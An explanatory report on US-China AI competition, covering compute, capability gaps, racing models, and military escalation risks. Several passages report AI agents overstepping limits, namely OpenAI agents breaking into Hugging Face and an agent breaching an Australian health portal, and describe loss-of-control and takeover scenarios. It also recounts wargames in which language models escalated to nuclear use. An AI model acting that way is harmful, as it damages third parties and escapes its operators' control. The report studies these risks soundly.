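# AI rivalry between major powers and the case for engaging China

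## Who is competing in AI, and which dangers cross borders?

The United States and China are the main rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and both governments regard a lead in AI as a strategic advantage. Some of the dangers from these systems can spread across borders. Many researchers and officials therefore argue that the two countries must engage with each other on AI safety while they compete. Others reply that talks will achieve little or will cause the United States to lose its lead. Much of the dispute depends on how far ahead one side is and which harms a country cannot keep out on its own.

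### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering biology questions and translating contracts. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text and other data, using a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the data well. Compute is the processing power used to train and run the model.

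Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, but labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably took about 6 × 10²⁴. If these estimates are roughly right, Grok 4 used more than eighty times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

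Developers do this work on specialised AI chips, which carry out many calculations at once, and they link thousands of them in data centres. How advanced a chip is depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, because a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, with Nvidia, the American market leader, and reports that Huawei's own network for linking its chips reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

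Developers also release their models in different ways. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users of an open-weight model can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for the compute. But it adds that after release the developer cannot monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can strip out its safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that the strongest American models are closed, while most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

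### Why the frontier lies in two countries

Developing frontier AI requires many chips and companies rich enough to buy them. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and counts 5,427 data centres in the United States. However, the United States does not fully control the supply, because a single company in Taiwan makes most of the chips inside AI data centres.

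China is a distant second to the United States in AI compute, but no other country comes close to it. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the models in an Epoch database and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it. (The database covers notable models and leaves out much else a country might do with AI.) The Chinese developers include large internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. They are short of both money and chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic do. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, named limited capital and US export controls on advanced chips as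 the two constraints.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that engineers or power stations will soon put China ahead of the United States in AI, though people who expect China to overtake often point to both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power does not help a developer who has no advanced chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

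### How close the two are

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a shorter lag of four months, or 8 points on the index. This lag is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, regardless of country, and it covers only the months since January 2026. The comparison overlaps a good deal with the one between Chinese and American models, because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 140.8. The two comparisons differ when a Chinese company keeps its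 best model closed or an American company publishes its model's weights.

The lag in months also depends on how it is counted. Scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three options: count from the next model above, count from the next one below, or fit smooth trend lines and compare those. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it lags by eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

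AISI's figures from July 2026 cover only cyberattacks. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. From these results, AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

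AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from this, and American tests support the warning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 in cyber skills, but only one from December 2025 overall.

The choice of tests can matter even more than the choice of skill. In May CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, but the lag was about two months on the tests that DeepSeek itself had reported. On a public set of hard science questions, V4-Pro scored 90 percent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while on a software test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 against 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across other benchmarks, with public tests understating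 the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI is a US government body, so its results should be read with some care, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

The lag seems to have grown since the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, on the same simulated network, the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its measure, at six to seven months. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months. It also cited the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored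 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which may explain part of that difference.

All these lags are measured between public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this makes China look closer than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure it gives as a personal estimate.

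Two widely quoted claims fall far outside this range. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". The Next Web (2026) took a similar figure from the Stanford report, in which the best American model had 1,503 points on the Arena leaderboard in March and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers. Its scale is like that of chess ratings, where percentages mean very little. A difference of 39 points implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That small edge in ordinary conversation is compatible with a large one on difficult software work.

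The other claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on November 20, 2026 that China was "probably many years behind". He was talking about China's effort to build its own chip industry, not about AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Independent evidence supports the claim that China is behind on chips, though not the number of years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

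China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models because Chinese companies also buy foreign chips, rent computers abroad and learn from American models. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the think tank IFP, which starts from the finding that the top American developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, including rented machines. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce, and several Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to it.

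Based on evidence from late 2026, publicly released Chinese models are roughly six to nine months behind American ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year, quite possibly as a free download.

### Dangers that cross borders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes these categories as a framework for talks between the two governments. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes malicious use as misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. That description leaves out the harm that states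 may do to each other with AI, which needs its own category.

**Misuse by non-state actors.** Publishing a fix for a security flaw also reveals the flaw, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A criminal in any country could download this Chinese model and use it against Firefox users elsewhere, and neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could switch that copy off. The stakes are higher in biology, where *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a warning from an international meeting of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. Travellers could soon carry an infectious agent released in one country to others.

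**Malfunctions** range from plain unreliability to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The most concern is about agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to the American broadcaster VOA. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In the Australian case, a foreign government had to deal with damage done by an American company's system.

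**Systemic risks** in the report include effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which come from the wide use of AI even when every system works as intended. If an American model lets a New York bank do without the programmers it used to hire through a contractor in India, those jobs disappear in a country that had no say over the model. Xiao thinks this group may be the least politically sensitive and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. That may be so, but each government can do most of what it wants about jobs and schools at home, so systemic risks give it less reason to need the other side than a stolen password or a virus does.

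A government may deliberately use AI to attack another, for instance through its computer networks. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, although this does not by itself mean that the Chinese state is behind them. Accidents are the harder problem. Xiao worries that the other side could mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system for deliberate hostility, and might have little time to find out which it was. A Chinese agent that strayed into an American power company's network would look much like a Chinese attack, at least for the first few hours.

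How a government interprets such an event depends on what it already believes about its rival. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Xiao sees this pattern in AI: US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

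Rivals can try to interrupt such a pattern by talking. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together researchers, former officials and others who do not speak for their governments. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or prior notice, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting weapons or technology. Xiao would start with a small one, in which agencies on each side name an emergency contact the other can call when an AI system does something unexpected.

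## How does competition between states make AI more dangerous?

A developer that leads its rival by six to nine months can spend at most that long on extra testing before it loses the lead. If its government thinks that coming second would be a disaster, even a one-month delay may seem too risky. Rivalry between states can also weaken domestic AI rules, stop researchers from sharing safety findings, and lead each side to expect the worst of the other.

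### What a race changes

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that ignoring safety makes it faster and easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work as well as people. The least careful developer may therefore finish first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that companies do compromise on safety under pressure. It lists cases from 2023 and 2024 in which leading AI companies rushed out products or fell short of their promises to invest in safety. Most of these cases come from press reports, and they show the effect of competition in general, not of competition with China.

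A government that fears falling behind may also hesitate to regulate. Baker and colleagues see this in both the United States and China. Lobbyists for American technology companies argued in Congress that strict safety rules would let China take the lead, and the push for regulation faded. The Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals as some in China argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Lobbyists would oppose costly rules in any case, so competition with China may have been a convenient justification as much as a cause of their opposition.

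President Trump has since taken a similar position. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (super intelligence, his name for AI), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He also said that AI has some bad elements that need careful management. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* presents cutting red tape and outpacing foreign competitors as parts of one strategy.

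The effect of secrecy is harder to measure. If a laboratory in California finds that a common method for controlling agents stops working on stronger models, laboratories in Beijing that use the same method need to know. But a full explanation may reveal how the Californian model works, and a government that regards the model as a strategic asset has a reason to forbid its publication. Companies do sometimes publish bad news today. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, sometimes wonders what would have happened if the company had kept quiet. A contractor on a classified project might have been forbidden to disclose such a break-in.

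When one side cannot see the other's safety work, it has to guess. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects leaders to assume that the other side is neglecting safety in a reckless race. Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that after talks with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another American attempt to contain China.

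These suspicions create a security dilemma in AI development. The United States might start a crash programme as insurance against a Chinese one, and Chinese officials might then see a threat that justifies their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so they doubt that it protects the country that does it.

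### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a rational developer would give up to win an AI race. Much of the later work on AI races starts from this model.

Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

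A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, and the runner-up may try to overtake by being less careful. If the leader chooses safety s and the runner-up accepts defeat, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e), since the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the loser. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety slightly below s − D. It then wins, and can expect a payoff of almost s − D. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

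s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can afford safety of at most D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula without the intermediate steps. For a lead of D = 0.2, which the runner-up could cancel by giving up a fifth of full safety, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
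| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing and just under 0.2 from overtaking, so it doesn't overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up would expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

In this formula, doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity, so both people who want a longer American lead and people who want better relations with China can cite the model. But a step that lengthens the lead may also increase the enmity. If the lead (D) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 62.5 percent.

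### Why knowing the rival's position can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters a great deal and skimping on safety gains little. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

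In the first of these cases, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster. The cut isn't worth it, so both teams choose full safety. Once the capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind (a small D) has to give up nearly all its safety. A leader that sees it is far ahead can keep more of its safety, but no more than the full safety it would have chosen without knowing the capabilities.

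This result does not hold at every step. With lower enmity and a bigger reward for skimping (e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5), the risk is 50 percent when teams have no information, 78 percent when they know only their own capability, and 67 percent when everything is public. The result would also be hard to use, because Armstrong and colleagues admit that outsiders have little control over what teams know and that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

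The number of teams also matters. With public capabilities, e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent. A contest between several companies can therefore be more dangerous than one between two countries, if the companies are as hostile to each other as the countries are.

### How well the assumptions hold

Trump talks as though the AI race will have a single winner. He told CNBC in July 2026 that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to The Morung Express' *Trump says US must win AI race*. In September he told a White House event that there would be only a winner and a loser. MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, notes that he gave no deadline and no conditions for winning. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) had made a similar complaint about the whole industry, that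 no two companies or experts agree on what the finish line is. But belief in a single prize may be enough to predict behaviour, because a leader who thinks second place is worthless will act as the model predicts even if second place turns out to be quite comfortable.

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that building it first would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and also defeated nuclear deterrence. If military power grew gradually instead, other states could build their own systems and keep up.

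*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the team that took the risk suffers. Who suffers depends on the accident. A developer has a strong reason to prevent a failure that would ruin it alone, but less reason to prevent one that would mostly hurt people in another country.

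Armstrong's model assumes that teams know exactly how much speed they gain and how much danger they add when they cut safety. Nobody in AI knows this, and it is not even certain that going slower is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that build up safety knowledge month by month while existing systems remain dangerous. In this model, delay helps because the laboratories learn more before they reach the most dangerous stage. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. A pause could therefore be worse than no pause if nobody used it for safety research.

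Each team in Armstrong's model chooses once and cannot react, whereas real developers can slow down, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while a safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

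If the danger above the threshold is low relative to profits, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A firm that is ahead eventually stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up, and two firms that are level and close to the threshold wait together for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Even when the danger is low, two firms that race forever at a small constant risk will eventually have a disaster.

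Information has a different effect in this model. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking a shared pause becomes more attractive. In Armstrong's model, teams make a single choice and learn about each other only before making it, whereas these firms can respond to each other's moves. The United States and China have already been reacting to each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the two countries.

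Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines trust between firms that cannot start again once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and would prefer to stop together. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. Better monitoring does not always help in the middle range. A firm that can quickly detect a rival's stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early becomes stable again.

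All of these models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players tended to choose the unsafe option when they were falling behind. If governments behave the same way, a longer American lead could make American development safer and Chinese development more reckless. But an experimental game is weak evidence about how a government would behave.

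### Would a rational state hold back?

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version, in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety always loses security, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula produces this result because it has no term for the damage from an AI disaster, which slowing down could help prevent.

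Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this would make building it dangerous for that state as well. Rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the developers lost control of the system, it would be strong enough to overwhelm their own country. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same power over their fellow citizens. A state that understands these risks should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

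The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so on these numbers a state would need very little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

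The numbers are invented, though, and an official who thought superintelligence was easy to control would choose different ones. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. The government therefore builds, because a 10 percent risk of losing control is lower than a 20 percent risk that its rival will build. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the rival's chance of building to below 10 percent.

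The two descriptions differ mainly over how dangerous the technology is, and evidence of danger could change which one fits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that both countries gain from mutual restraint, but a government that restrains its companies when the other does not remains exposed to foreign progress.

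### Do firms or states drive the race?

Thorbecke doubts the claim, often made by executives, that they cannot slow down because of China. She writes that the fiercest pressure on American AI companies since the release of ChatGPT seems to have come from each other. Axios noted in 2025 that the calls to beat China came largely from the industry itself, which had direct access to the White House. Companies that want fewer rules and more public support have an obvious reason to make such calls.

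Gan's model shows that companies could produce a dangerous race without any foreign rival. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, that advance takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much of their compute goes to making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

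Most of the difference between racing and following the common rule comes from the prize. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025 of hazard. For a racing laboratory, it must remove about 0.083. The cost of waiting for profits accounts for 0.0025 of that, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the laboratory's reduced chance of winning the prize if it waits.

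These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the pull of the prize so that the laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize accounts for less of the gap. Even then, it is hard to blame China for all of the risk in the model.

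It also shows why one company can do little alone. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, and that reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Executives have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September Amodei publicly called for slower development, and the heads of several other American AI firms supported him. Such statements are easy to make while nobody can hold the speakers to them. Critics also warn that government intervention might mainly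 protect the companies already in front.

Rivalry between states matters most because it gives governments a reason to hold back on regulating AI. Companies could not easily enforce a common rule on each other. A government could impose one, but the American government cites foreign competition as a reason to limit regulation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

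Rivalry between states also makes it harder to slow laboratories by having them share their research. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China is unlikely to accept this, because Chinese laboratories could read the findings too.

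On this evidence, rivalry between companies probably drives most of the current pace of AI development, and rivalry between states makes governments less willing to slow it. That could change if a government took over frontier development. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. If the US government ran such a programme, officials would have to choose directly between safety and speed, with China as their main competitor.

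## How could AI turn a military crisis into a war?

Rivalry can also lead to disaster through the armed forces, which are adopting AI quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but that AI makes people more likely to launch them. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, AI could leave leaders too little time to decide, give them bad advice, start fighting before they know about it, or make them fear for their nuclear forces.

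### Four routes from crisis to war

When a warning system detects an incoming missile, officers must check that the warning is real, work out where the missile is heading and advise a leader, who decides how to respond. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for this at 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, use AI-enabled navigation and control to manoeuvre around sensors. They are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but the defender detects them later and may have less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials had days to discard some of their most dangerous early proposals.

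AI could also give leaders more time to decide, by analysing radar data faster than officers can. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the question of whether better data and decision support lower nuclear risk or just make escalation faster and harder to follow. The answer depends partly on how a government uses the time it saves. If it strikes sooner, its rival also has less time to decide.

Bad advice from AI can lead to war even if people make every decision. A system that combines satellite images and intercepted messages might mistake a Chinese exercise for preparations to invade, and American officers might pass on its conclusion without checking it. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. It also warns that commanders will receive lists of options from an algorithm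 that omits more creative solutions. If the list leaves out a phone call to Beijing, for example, a president might pick the mildest option on it without considering a call.

Military data will not easily fix these errors, because no two wars are alike. AI Frontiers points out that records from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to a war between major powers. Opponents will also try to cause errors. China has recently used wargames to practise ways to "break intelligence", in preparation for battles in which each side's AI distorts what the other side's AI perceives.

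An autonomous weapon could start the fighting by itself. Suppose a Chinese underwater drone misidentifies an American ship and attacks it, and leaders in Washington don't know that Beijing never ordered the attack. If the United States bombs the drone's base before China can explain, China has to respond to a deliberate attack. Xiao Junyong, a law professor in Beijing, warns in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) that operators may have too little time to intervene once such a system makes an escalatory move. Similarly, a military cyber agent that strayed as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face might disable a network that carries nuclear warnings.

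AI could also threaten a country's nuclear deterrent, which works only if enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Submarines and mobile launchers survive because they are hard to find. One concern ChinaTalk lists is that future AI could make submarines easy to detect. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller, with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of each arsenal, China would have 60 warheads left and the United States 370. American leaders might hope to intercept most of those 60.

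Fear alone could make a crisis more dangerous. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at the RAND Corporation, said that AI might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate" (World Economic Forum, 2018). A government with that fear might build more warheads, or it might plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Its rival would struggle to reassure it, because a country can't easily prove that it is unable to find a submarine.

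Conventional fighting can produce the same fear. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to keep decisions about nuclear and conventional targets separate. If AI helps American forces find Chinese missile launchers, and some of those launchers carry nuclear weapons, China could see an attack on the launchers as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

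It is uncertain how likely these scenarios are. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published. None concerned nuclear decisions, though published requests may leave out secret projects. AI Frontiers adds that the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which both sides used AI heavily, did not follow the scenarios that worry researchers. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so that war could not test most of them. The American position has also been unclear. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether AI belongs in nuclear command.

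### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot test these dangers in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations with five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 turns. The countries could exchange messages and choose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

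GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. Nuclear actions made up only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took, but a simulation can contain hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation even without any initial conflict. For GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, the share was about 7 percent. Rivera and colleagues also scored the severity of all actions and found no significant de-escalation by any model over the 14 turns. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern they could predict.

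*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer contest between two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

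At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The only exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. Each model played a country 14 times, with these results:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
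| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. In Payne's games, an accident sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through such an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

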